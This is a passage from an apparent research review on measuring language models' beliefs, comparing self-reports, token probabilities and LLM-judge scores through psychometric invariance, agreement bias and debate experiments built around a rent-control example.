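The first rent-control reading of 80 converts to 62, so the change to 55 is −7 instead of −25. If the readings are noisy, the researcher would need many more than two anchors, and the anchors would have to resemble the claim under study. "Paris is in France" is a poor anchor because the model will rate it at 100 whether or not it has started using the middle of the scale differently. Similarly, anchors that the model defends without concessions would not reveal a judge's bias against concessions.

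The data alone also cannot show that the anchors are invariant. A search for items without differential functioning compares each item with the others, so if the judge scores every claim 24 points too low, the search passes them all. At least one assumption has to come from outside the data. Smolin and Wilder explicitly assume, in their formula for stated probabilities, that the expected stated probability equals the latent belief. This gives stated probability an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1 by definition. It is a reasonable way to fix the scale, but if a model overstated every probability by 10 points, the inferred beliefs would tend to be too high as well.

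### Agreement bias in language models

One common source of a shifted intercept is a tendency to agree, or to disagree, whatever the statement says. Pairing each statement with its opposite exposes it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use this idea to separate the trait a questionnaire is meant to measure from the bias. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward statements, R the average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

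trait = m + (F − R) / 2 and bias = (F + R) / 2 − m.

Suppose that a model rates the rent-control claim at 80 and its negation at 40. The estimated belief is 50 + 20 = 70, and the bias is 60 − 50 = 10. If the two ratings later fall to 70 and 30, the estimated belief is still 70 and the bias has gone to zero. A researcher who had asked only about the original claim would have reported a fall of 10 points. This kind of change in how a respondent uses the scale is one form of response shift. (The second statement has to be a true negation. A model can consistently reject both "rent control reduces supply" and "rent control increases supply".)

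Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in the trait being measured, those who agree more with the forward items should agree less with the reversed ones. Across the five traits, the correlation between average agreement with the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" therefore also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". The study's formula for the share of variation due to bias, (1 + correlation) / 2, gives 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for the people.

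The bias also explains why such questionnaires can look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the models' answers cohered well when nearly all the items pointed the same way, and hardly at all when half were reversed. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the coherence of the answers was −0.95. The pattern also held for answers read from logits instead of generated text, so switching to token probabilities doesn't avoid the problem.

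The 81–90% figure describes differences between models on human personality items, many of which presuppose a body or a social life, so I would not apply it to factual or political beliefs. It also doesn't measure how much of a change in one model's beliefs is due to bias. A model with a strong tendency to agree can still rank claims sensibly, and a constant tendency cancels out of a before-and-after comparison unless the researcher changes the instrument. The same correction would not work for all models, because some tended to agree and others to disagree. The bias was fairly stable within one type of instrument but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so it is risky to correct one channel with an estimate from another. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones, 0.23 against 0.48 on the study's measure, though the average person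 had only 0.09.

Earlier work had already found that human personality tests fail at the configural level when given to language models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a five-trait test. None of the models' answers showed the five separate groups of items that appear in human data. With one factor per trait, the best average CFI for a language model was .78 and the human figure was .79, both well short of the conventional .95. With three sub-factors per trait, however, the human CFI rose to .90 and GPT-4's fell to .55 or less. Because the basic factor model fitted so badly, the study did not go on to test whether loadings or intercepts were equal. Llama 2 had a reliability coefficient of .94 in one setting where the one-factor CFI was .49, so a high reliability coefficient is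 little evidence that the items measure what they should.

Sühr and colleagues (2026) compare how strongly the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loads on open-mindedness in people and in GPT-4. In people the standardised loading is .60, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in answers. In GPT-4 it is .25, so the trait explains about 6%. The item would be a poor measure of open-mindedness in GPT-4 even if the model's average answer matched the human one.

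### One model and many propositions

The GPT-4 loading comes from one model answering the questionnaire 100 times, whereas the human loading comes from 470 people. People differ from one another in lasting ways, but repeated runs of one model differ only because of random sampling and the earlier answers in the conversation. We would expect a low loading in the repeated runs if GPT-4's level of open-mindedness were nearly the same in every run. The paper acknowledges that treating a model as a population is disputable.

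A factor model needs many rows of data, and the researcher has to decide what each row stands for.

| Each row is | Example | What a loading describes |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Meyer and colleagues, 56 models | How a reading differs between models |
| One run of a questionnaire | Sühr and colleagues, 100 runs of GPT-4 | How answers vary together between runs |
| A proposition or case | Smolin and Wilder, 500 cases per domain | How a reading differs between one model's beliefs |

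When each row of the data is a different model, a shared factor may reflect something other than the intended variable. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind benchmark scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. If larger models both rate true claims higher and write more convincing essays about them, the self-report and the judge's score will correlate across models even if neither changes when a given model's beliefs change.

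The rent-control researcher has one model, so propositions are the natural rows of the dataset. The model rates several hundred claims, the judge scores a statement about each, and the analysis estimates how the two readings vary with the underlying belief. Applying the result to a debate also requires assuming that a reading responds to a change in one belief over time as it does to differences between beliefs, which could easily be false. A judge might give 90 to every claim the model accepts outright, 70 to any it supports with reservations, and 10 to every claim it rejects. The scores would track belief well across the whole set, but if the model's belief about rent control fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the score could stay at 70.

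Smolin and Wilder found that as models become more capable, their yes/no decisions come closer to following a threshold in the latent belief. Like the yes/no judge described earlier, such a decision can stay the same when the belief changes a lot, or flip when it changes only slightly. A single loading estimated over all the cases would hide this.

The respondent may also be a single conversation rather than the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then copied it and elicited beliefs from the copies separately. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so two conversations with the same model can reflect different beliefs about the same case. If the researcher asks for the second rating in a fresh conversation, that rating comes from a respondent that never took part in the debate.

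### Is the requirement too strict?

Full invariance rarely holds in practice, and political scientists disagree about how much that matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that measures do worse on the tests because they pick up large differences between countries. When nearly everyone in a country answers close to the end of a scale, the answers vary little, so the correlations and loadings within that country are low, which the test counts as inconsistency. Welzel and colleagues would judge a measure by whether national averages relate to other variables as theory predicts, and they give examples of measures that pass this check but fail the invariance tests. Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that such correlations are informative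 only if the averages are comparable, which is the point in dispute.

Part of Welzel's argument applies to language models. A model that is rightly certain of 95 out of 100 easy facts will give nearly constant ratings, so a low loading on those facts would not show that the rating is a bad instrument. The researcher should add harder claims before concluding that. But Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument about subtracting one instrument's scores from another's, because correlations with outside variables can't validate the difference. If the judge's scores were all 18 points lower than the self-reports, they would correlate with every outside variable exactly as well as they would without the gap, and the 25-point update would still be mostly artifact.

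Readings can be compared if the gap between the instruments has a known bound, even if it isn't zero. If anchors showed that the gap was at most 3 points, a measured fall of 25 points would still mean a real fall of at least 22. A pass or fail on the CFI rule doesn't give such a bound.

### Tests that cross channels

No published study seems to have fitted a full invariance model to a language model's beliefs across self-report, token probabilities, judges and probes, let alone before and after an update. Several have tested parts of the invariance condition, most often by checking whether two channels agree about the same thing.

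The classic tool for this is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. The researcher measures several traits with several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate with each other, and more strongly than measurements of different traits do, even when those share a method. If a model's self-report on rent control correlates more with its self-report on minimum wages than with a judge's reading of its views on rent control, the self-reports may mostly reflect how the model tends to answer self-report questions.

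*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies these criteria to language models playing assigned characters, using methods that include self-report and judged open-ended answers. In 99% of 360 tests, two methods agreed about a trait better than chance. In 79%, the agreement also exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and in 71% it exceeded those between different traits measured by the same method. Respectfulness passed every test, but creative imagination met the last criterion in only 18% of its tests. Average agreement was high (.73), perhaps partly because the characters gave the models something definite to express.

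Results are weaker when models are not assigned characters. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared eight models' numerical ratings of wellbeing and interest with probes for those concepts and for others. The wellbeing ratings tracked the wellbeing probe only 0.07 standard deviations more than the strongest of the other probes, and for interest the difference was zero. Neither result was statistically significant. The ratings are of states, not propositions, so they bear on belief only by analogy.

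In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared models' self-reports on traits designed for language models, such as caution and verbosity, with ratings of their behaviour by people and model judges. The people and the judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of .51 across models, but the self-reports correlated only .09 with the human ratings. For one trait, responsiveness, Contreras also checked whether a single latent variable could underlie all three readings. If it did, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31, but it was .18. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance, so Contreras could not reject a single common factor.

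These checks, like the correlations with outside variables, cannot detect a constant gap between the instruments. An instrument can also be accurate on average and still have a weak loading. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence with a probe and with agreement among sampled answers, on 842 questions that had all three signals. After calibration, verbal confidence had the smallest average error, mainly because it stayed close to the overall rate of correct answers, but it separated right from wrong answers about half as well as agreement among samples did. Its intercept was about right but its loading was low, so a researcher who checked only the average would have chosen the least sensitive instrument.

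A real change in belief can also be mistaken for an effect of the method. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod scheme for evaluating language models in which extending a conversation over more turns counts as a method, alongside paraphrase and translation. That suits a study of stability, but in a study of persuasion the extra turns are the treatment, and the scheme would count the resulting change of belief as method variance.

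*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether channels can be combined. The study presented 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models and collected ratings of possible responses, choices between them, free answers and hidden states. It allows a combined value profile only if the readings are reliable, cover enough of the situations and transfer from one format to another on the same items. No configuration qualified. Ratings predicted choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data, and the value profiles from ratings and choices had a median rank correlation of .73, against .43 for ratings and free answers. The obstacle was coverage, since the main scoring method found no values in nearly half of the free answers. The study therefore leaves the case for pooling unproven without showing that the formats measure different things.

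Smolin and Wilder come closest to testing for equal loadings and intercepts. They presented the same decision to a language model as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs for the two possible errors, and as a bet. They then fitted a statistical model with one shared intercept and slope to two of these framings and used it to predict decisions under the third. For the most capable language models, the predictions remained highly accurate, as we would expect if the three framings were close to invariant. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than when each framing had its own parameters. Some of these weaker models appeared to hold a single belief but translate it into decisions differently under each framing, so switching from bets to thresholds could change the decision without changing the belief. However, all three framings produce written decisions, and a bet differs from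 a threshold far less than a rating differs from a judge's score of a speech.

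## Do a model's stated answers match its token probabilities?

In the rent-control case, the smallest change of channel would be to read the probability of the model's next token instead of asking it for a rating. Most comparisons since 2023 have found that these two readings often disagree, even though both come from the same network, often after nearly the same prompt. The size of the disagreement depends on the model, the form of the question and the exact text of the prompt.

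### Early comparisons, 2023–2024

The early studies used models that are now long out of date, but researchers are still measuring the problems those studies identified. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out which word a model expects next. The direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and reads the probabilities of "is" and "are". The indirect method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, then reads the probabilities of the same two answers. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same distribution both times. Across six Flan-T5 and GPT-3 models, the direct method usually did at least as well on tests of grammar and plausibility. The correlation between the two readings tended to weaken as the task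 moved away from plain word prediction. Both readings were token probabilities, so the gap came from asking the question, not from turning probabilities into written text.

The answer a model writes can differ from the one its first-token probabilities favor. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full reply. In the Llama 2 family, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals explained many of the mismatches, but far from all. On factual questions, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its full reply and 34.9% when graded on its first token.

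The text answers were also more stable than the first-token answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, repeatedly shuffled the options and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits for the first token and 0.68 bits for the text. For Mistral 7B, which nearly always began its reply with the option letter, it was 0.52 bits for both.

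Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared a model's stated answers with what they call its revealed belief. To get the stated answer, they asked for the probability that a fair die lands on face 2. To get the revealed belief, they had the model complete a sentence ending "The die lands on face" and read the probabilities of the numbers. The larger models almost always stated the right probability for a single die, but in most settings their completions favoured face 1. But when given the partial information that the die had landed on an even face, the models gave the odd faces almost no probability in their completions, while their stated answers were often wrong.

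Mondal and colleagues treat the completion probabilities as the model's exact beliefs, but these probabilities reflect predictions of what a writer would put next. A model could represent a die as fair and still predict that writers will choose 1 more often than 5. Similarly, the probability of "reduces" after "Rent control" would depend partly on how often people write about rent control's harms. The probability of "True" after a direct question is closer to a measure of the model's belief, though it has problems too.

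### What the first token can miss

Instruction tuning teaches a model a style of reply, so the first token may begin a refusal ("I") or a preamble ("Sure") instead of giving the answer. In *Look at the Text*, Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter came second or third. Using the token probabilities at that later position made the results slightly more robust, but still less robust than the text answers.

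Newer models can have an even stronger preference for one opening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B put 0.995 of the probability on its favourite first token when solving school mathematics problems. That token began a worked solution rather than an answer. But if an opening that was not an answer took as large a share in a reply on rent control, the coverage described earlier would be at most half a percent, and the normalised reading would not show it. A provider that returns probabilities for only five tokens may also leave out an option label, although in *MORABLES* (2025) the labels consistently appeared among the 20 tokens whose probabilities GPT-4o returned.

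Option labels can also affect the answers. When the instructions of Wang, Ma and colleagues included a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. The text answers were spread more evenly. Mondal and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B strongly favoured "Left" over "Right" even though the prompt described them as equally likely. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work showing that correcting for the order and labelling of options moves models' survey answers towards a uniform distribution. Some apparent opinions may therefore be partly a preference for a letter.

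The measured probability also depends on how much the model has already written. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the probability of the final answer at each step of a model's reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, most readings were close to either the level without reasoning or the level after all of it. The probability jumped from one level to the other after 43–68% of the reasoning in that model, but often after only 13–23% in Gemma 4 26B. In a small experiment with vision-language models, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked for an answer several times in one conversation. After the first round, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1. If the rent-control researcher measured the probability in a fresh conversation before the debate and in the debate conversation afterwards, the model could appear to have become certain only because its earlier answers were in the context.

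### Level, ranking and calibration

Two channels can disagree in ways that need different fixes. The last three columns of this table show invented token readings for three policy claims.

| Claim about | Self-report | Lower level | Uneven spacing | Different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wages | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Rent control | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Congestion charges | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

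If the token readings are all 0.30 lower than the stated answers, the researcher can add 0.30. If the spacing is uneven but the order is the same, an increasing curve fitted to many claims can convert one reading into the other. If the order differs, no increasing curve works, because increasing curves preserve order and this one would have to move the claim about minimum wages from last place to first.

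Calibration compares a reading with the truth instead of with another reading. A channel is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives 0.8 are true. Suppose half of 100 claims are true. A channel that reads 0.5 for every claim is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that reads 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones. Their averages agree as well, yet they differ by 0.5 on every single claim. Calibrating two channels separately therefore doesn't make them interchangeable. (It also requires an answer key, which contested policy claims lack.)

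*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token probability on the same questions. Subtracting a constant would not fully correct this gap, because the failures were worst where the first-token probabilities were most spread out. In the linear model, this means the loadings differ as well as the intercepts.

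*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on ranking, from tests of Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Six measures of the answer's token probability together explained only 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. The researchers then replaced the line-break activation on a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token had no such effect.

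Stated confidence in this model therefore contains information that the token probability does not, and it seems to draw on a separate evaluation that the model makes after completing its answer. The token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time and stated confidence did so 71% of the time, so both are informative. But if they reflect partly different things, rescaling one cannot recover the other.

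Stated answers and token probabilities also produce different rankings when they measure values instead of facts. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models standard questionnaires on ten values and five personality traits. They then measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to real requests. Human ratings had linked these replies to the same values and traits. Each method yields a ranking, such as benevolence above power.

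| Comparison | Values: mean rank correlation | Traits: mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The trait correlations for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, a spread that is unsurprising with only five traits to rank. The average gap is better established, and it remained after Song and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for reply length. Apart from a few regularities, the direction of the disagreement varied between models, so no single correction would work for all of them. The disagreement may arise partly because it is obvious what questionnaire items measure. When the researchers disguised the items, the models answered less consistently. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they found similar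 to their own thinking, so the two methods do not measure entirely different things.

The widest comparison of calibration is *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), which tests 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the option letter was the best calibrated of four signals, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges such as "probably", and a stated percentage. Some stated percentages for the chosen option were below 25%, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25% if the four probabilities sum to one.

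That order did not hold for free-text answers. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of similar confidence, was 0.537 for the average token probability and 0.490 for hedges, both very poor. Instruction tuning also tended to worsen the calibration of letter probabilities and improve that of stated confidence. Fine-tuning a model between two readings may therefore change the gap between the channels as well as the belief.

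The difference between channels can also depend on language. On one set of exam questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found about the same calibration error for both channels in English, but in African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the African-language questions. A study that tracked only confidence would miss these changes of answer, because confidence refers to whichever answer the model chose. If a model says "True" with confidence 0.8 and later "False" with confidence 0.8, its belief that the statement is true has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2.

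### The prompt decides which signal looks better

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Kim and Kang show that part of the reason may be where researchers read the token probability. They kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions (20 settings). They judged each signal by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

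| Signal | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70.2% |
| Token score after the bare question | 56.8% |
| Token score in the prompt that produced the answer | 75.7% |

Stated confidence is clearly better than the first of the two token scores and worse than the second. The token score improved in all 20 settings, and in eight of them the ranking of the two signals reversed by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence even though it didn't mention confidence.

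The average calibration error of the token score hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in the original prompt, so which context gave better calibrated scores depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above one half and in none of those below one half.

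The ranking problem was much smaller in a multiple-choice format that asked for a single letter. Which signal was better on the ranking measure never changed, and the average shift was 4.3 points instead of 18.9. A "True" or "False" reading of the rent-control claim resembles that format, so it should be less fragile than the score of a free-text answer. Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score in the same prompt the researcher will use, and reporting that prompt in full.

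### Self-report against self-report

Changing the wording or scale of a self-report question also changes the instrument. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats for reporting confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, testing each model on six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. Before collecting the data, they set a target rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair of formats. The highest correlation, between the verbal labels and the choice to answer or pass, was only 0.25.

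In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost two and a pass scored zero. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

points from answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. At a confidence of 0.90 it can expect 0.7 points. Yet, as mentioned earlier, the models passed on about a quarter of the answers that they rated at 90 or more. At least one of the two formats was therefore not expressing the probability the researchers had asked for.

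Most of the integers were so high that they could correlate only weakly with anything, which partly explains why the two pairs that include them agreed even less. It can't explain the 0.25, which comes from the pair without them. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure token probabilities, so their results concern the stated side of the comparison. Their nearest substitute was agreement among ten sampled answers.

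Their study also shows how rescaling can make two signals seem to agree more. Across all the test questions, raw stated confidence correlated at 0.086 with a probe's output. After the researchers calibrated each signal within each cell, the correlation rose to 0.83. Most of that increase reflects differences in difficulty between cells, since calibration moves both signals towards the cell's accuracy. The increase is therefore little evidence that the signals agree on individual questions.

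Bunching is common in larger samples of models too. Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) found that the three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of six models' confidence ratings on the usual 0–100 scale. No rescaling can separate two claims that both received 95. Ratings from 0 to 20 distinguished right from wrong answers better, after allowing for accuracy, so multiplying them by five would not reproduce the 0–100 ratings.

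One remedy combines the two channels. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) computes an expected rating from the model's probabilities for each digit of its stated rating. Suppose the model writes 80, but its probabilities were 0.7 for 8 and 0.3 for 7 as the first digit, and 0.6 for 0 and 0.4 for 5 as the second. The expected rating is 77 + 2 = 79. If the first digit's probabilities later become 0.55 and 0.45, the model will probably still write 80, but the expected rating falls to 77.5. In tests, this method almost eliminated the bunching and ranked answers better than either channel alone. It still needs access to log-probabilities, and its results still depend on how the rating question is worded.

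Even the spelling of an answer can change the probability a model states for it. Kim and Kang gave models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms and asked for the probability that each was correct. The form closer to the models' own usage got 11.4 points more, while a correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one. Contreras cites earlier work in which the same model gave effectively opposite personality profiles when the prompts were paraphrased. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) explains that a human survey keeps the questionnaire separate from the respondent, whereas a prompt is the measuring instrument and also helps determine which respondent answers. Rewording the rent-control question may therefore change both the instrument and the respondent.

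### Stated probabilities and decisions in stronger models

More capable models are at least more consistent in what they write. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probability a model reports with the one implied by a series of yes/no decisions. Each decision has a threshold, and the model should act only if its probability is at least that high. If it acts at thresholds up to 0.7 and declines from 0.8 upwards, its implied probability lies between them. The reported and implied probabilities were closer in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. The comparison left out series in which a model switched between acting and declining more than once, but these made up at most 4.5% of series for the Claude and Gemini models.

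Because of the framing effects that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models, a model's action can also depart from its stated probability even when the instructions fix the threshold. The strongest models mostly did not have this problem.

These results suggest that switching between a stated probability and a written decision is safer in frontier models than Ghosh's results for small models imply. They don't show that either matches the model's token probabilities. Direct comparisons come mostly from open-weight models, because many frontier providers don't return the log-probabilities needed.

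## Does a judge find in the model's text the belief that the model reports?

In the rent-control case, the second reading of 55 came from a judge that saw only the closing statement. The score depended on that statement, but also on the judge's rubric, its cutoffs between categories, its preferences about writing, and its rule for text it could not score.

### From text to score

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a judge as forming a continuous impression of a text and then reporting the band it falls in. Suppose two judges both place the closing statement at 68 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. If one judge's cut point between "leaning agree" and "strongly agree" is 65 and the other's is 70, they will give the statement different labels.

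Psychometricians estimate such differences with many-facet Rasch models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human and model raters of summaries. Without its term for the aspect of the summary being rated, the formula for two neighbouring categories is

log(P(higher) / P(lower)) = strength of the text − severity of the judge − threshold.

If a text has a strength of 1 and the threshold between two adjacent categories is 0.5, a judge with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 0.5 for the higher category. When it picks one of the two, it picks the higher one 62% of the time. A judge with a severity of 1 does so 38% of the time. Severity acts like an intercept because it shifts all of a judge's scores in the same direction. The thresholds are separate parameters, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) gives the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as an example. If two judges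 differ only in that threshold, they will disagree mainly about texts near that boundary, and adding a constant to one judge's scores won't remove the disagreement.

Model judges aren't all biased in the same direction. Those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) placed items lower than human raters did. They may have tended to avoid the top levels, but the data could not separate this explanation from several others. Style also affects judges' ratings. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, against .44 for human raters. If a judge also treated length as a sign of conviction, a longer closing statement would get a higher score for the same position.

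### The same rubric for judge and debaters

Qian allows an unusually direct comparison because the judge and the debating models used the same rubric. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions about social and political issues. Some committees were made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others of three different GPT-5.6 models, and others of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from three developers. On each turn, a model replied to another member's argument, labelled its agreement with that argument on a four-level scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and gave its current answer to the survey question. Models were told to look for common ground on friendly turns and to stress-test every position on hostile turns, and were given no instruction about tone on neutral turns.

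The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw the question, the argument and the reply, but not the label, the tone instruction or the model's name. Its label matched the debater's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies, depending on the committee. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71–0.85:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In two-member committees of identical models, observed agreement was 91.3% and kappa was 0.81, which implies about 54% agreement by chance. Chance agreement is high because most labels were "strongly agree". Even so, the result is good by the standards of model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33–41 percentage points for all 21 judges it tested, whereas the difference in Qian's study was at most 11.

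The remaining mismatches between the judge's ratings and the debaters' labels were lopsided. The judge confirmed at least 97.5% of the "strongly agree" labels, but it rated 19.1–27.7% of the "leaning agree" replies as "strongly agree" and 7.0–21.4% of the "leaning disagree" replies as "strongly disagree". In committees of identical models, the judge found more agreement than the debater reported for about 7% of replies, and less for at most 1.5%. In the committees from three developers, it erred towards disagreement slightly more often than towards agreement, and it read roughly one in six "leaning agree" replies as disagreement. A correction estimated on one kind of committee would therefore be wrong for another.

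The judge and the debaters' labels can agree on most replies and still differ widely on the share of strong agreement. On hostile turns in the two-member committees of identical models, the debaters labelled 16.7% of their replies "strongly agree" and 71.3% "leaning agree". The judge raised 27.7% of the "leaning agree" replies in these committees, nearly all of which came from hostile turns, to "strongly agree". At that rate, it would rate about 36% of hostile replies "strongly agree". A researcher who used the labels for one batch of hostile replies and the judge for the next would see strong agreement rise by about 20 points even if the debaters had not changed. On friendly turns, the two channels give almost the same share (92–93%), so the difference between friendly and hostile turns would be smaller on the judge's ratings (about 56 points) than on the labels (about 76).

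The gap between the channels also depended on the debaters' instructions. In a supplementary experiment with the models from three developers, Qian privately instructed one debater to oppose the message it was answering. The judge then rated 57.3% of that debater's "leaning disagree" replies as "strongly disagree", compared with 21.4% in the ordinary debates. Correcting the judge's ratings in this experiment by the gap measured in ordinary debates would have left much of the gap in place.

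Qian checked the judge on 50 replies. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with it on 44, and a human author agreed with it on 43. This is reasonable evidence that the judge applied the rubric sensibly to the text. The agreement doesn't show which channel is closer to the truth when they differ, because a debater may leave reservations out of its reply.

### Agreement with an argument or belief in a claim

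The tone instruction had a large effect on how much agreement the models reported. Across the six settings, 70.7–96.3% of replies on friendly turns carried the label "strongly agree", compared with 9.5–19.3% on hostile turns. But when Qian compared each model's first answer to the survey question with its last, the chosen option was the same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Anyone who treated agreement with the other debater as the model's belief would therefore have found a large change, even though the survey answers rarely changed.

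Most of this discrepancy comes from what was asked rather than from who read the text. Qian also gave the judge pairs of position statements by the same model, one from before the debate and one from its last turn, and asked whether the main conclusion had changed. The judge found a change in at most 6.4% of pairs in any setting, close to the rate at which the models switched options. A judge's readings and a model's self-reports can therefore show similar rates of change when both address the original claim.

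As the debate about university education showed, a model can weaken its reasons without changing its conclusion, and a judge may confuse the two. Qian read token probabilities from Qwen and Inkling and found that, once a model had stated an answer, the probability of that option averaged 92–97% and barely changed between turns. Qian also had the models rate their earlier position statements from 1 to 7 after reading either the other debater's argument or neutral filler. When both debaters leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's expected rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's was only 0.13 lower after the argument.

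The option a model chooses can also change when its underlying view has hardly moved. Terra first said that homosexuality was "not a moral issue", on the grounds that an orientation harms nobody. Inkling argued that the survey question is really about whether people accept gay relationships. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable". Its self-report changed category, but a judge who was asked whether Terra condemned homosexuality would have said no both times.

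A model's text may also contain no sign of the position the model takes when forced to choose. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models pick a side on 220 contested questions. They then asked the models, in fresh conversations, to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way. Two judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, and their scores correlated at 0.98. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the public policy questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. But when a user asked for help thinking through a policy question, both models reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, and their average scores were nearly the same. Muse stated no view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. Better judges would not recover Muse's choices from such neutral text.

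A debate speech has the opposite problem if someone assigned the model its side. All six models argued for either side at close to full strength, whatever they had chosen themselves. Pradhan and colleagues separated a model's own lean from the effect of the request by using two replies to each question, one for each requested side. They scored both so that positive numbers favoured the model's own choice. If the scores are +3 when the request matches that choice and −1 when it doesn't, their average, 1, measures the model's own lean, and half their difference, 2, measures the effect of the request. The rent-control researcher has only one closing statement, so they can't do this calculation.

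### Two readings of the same reply

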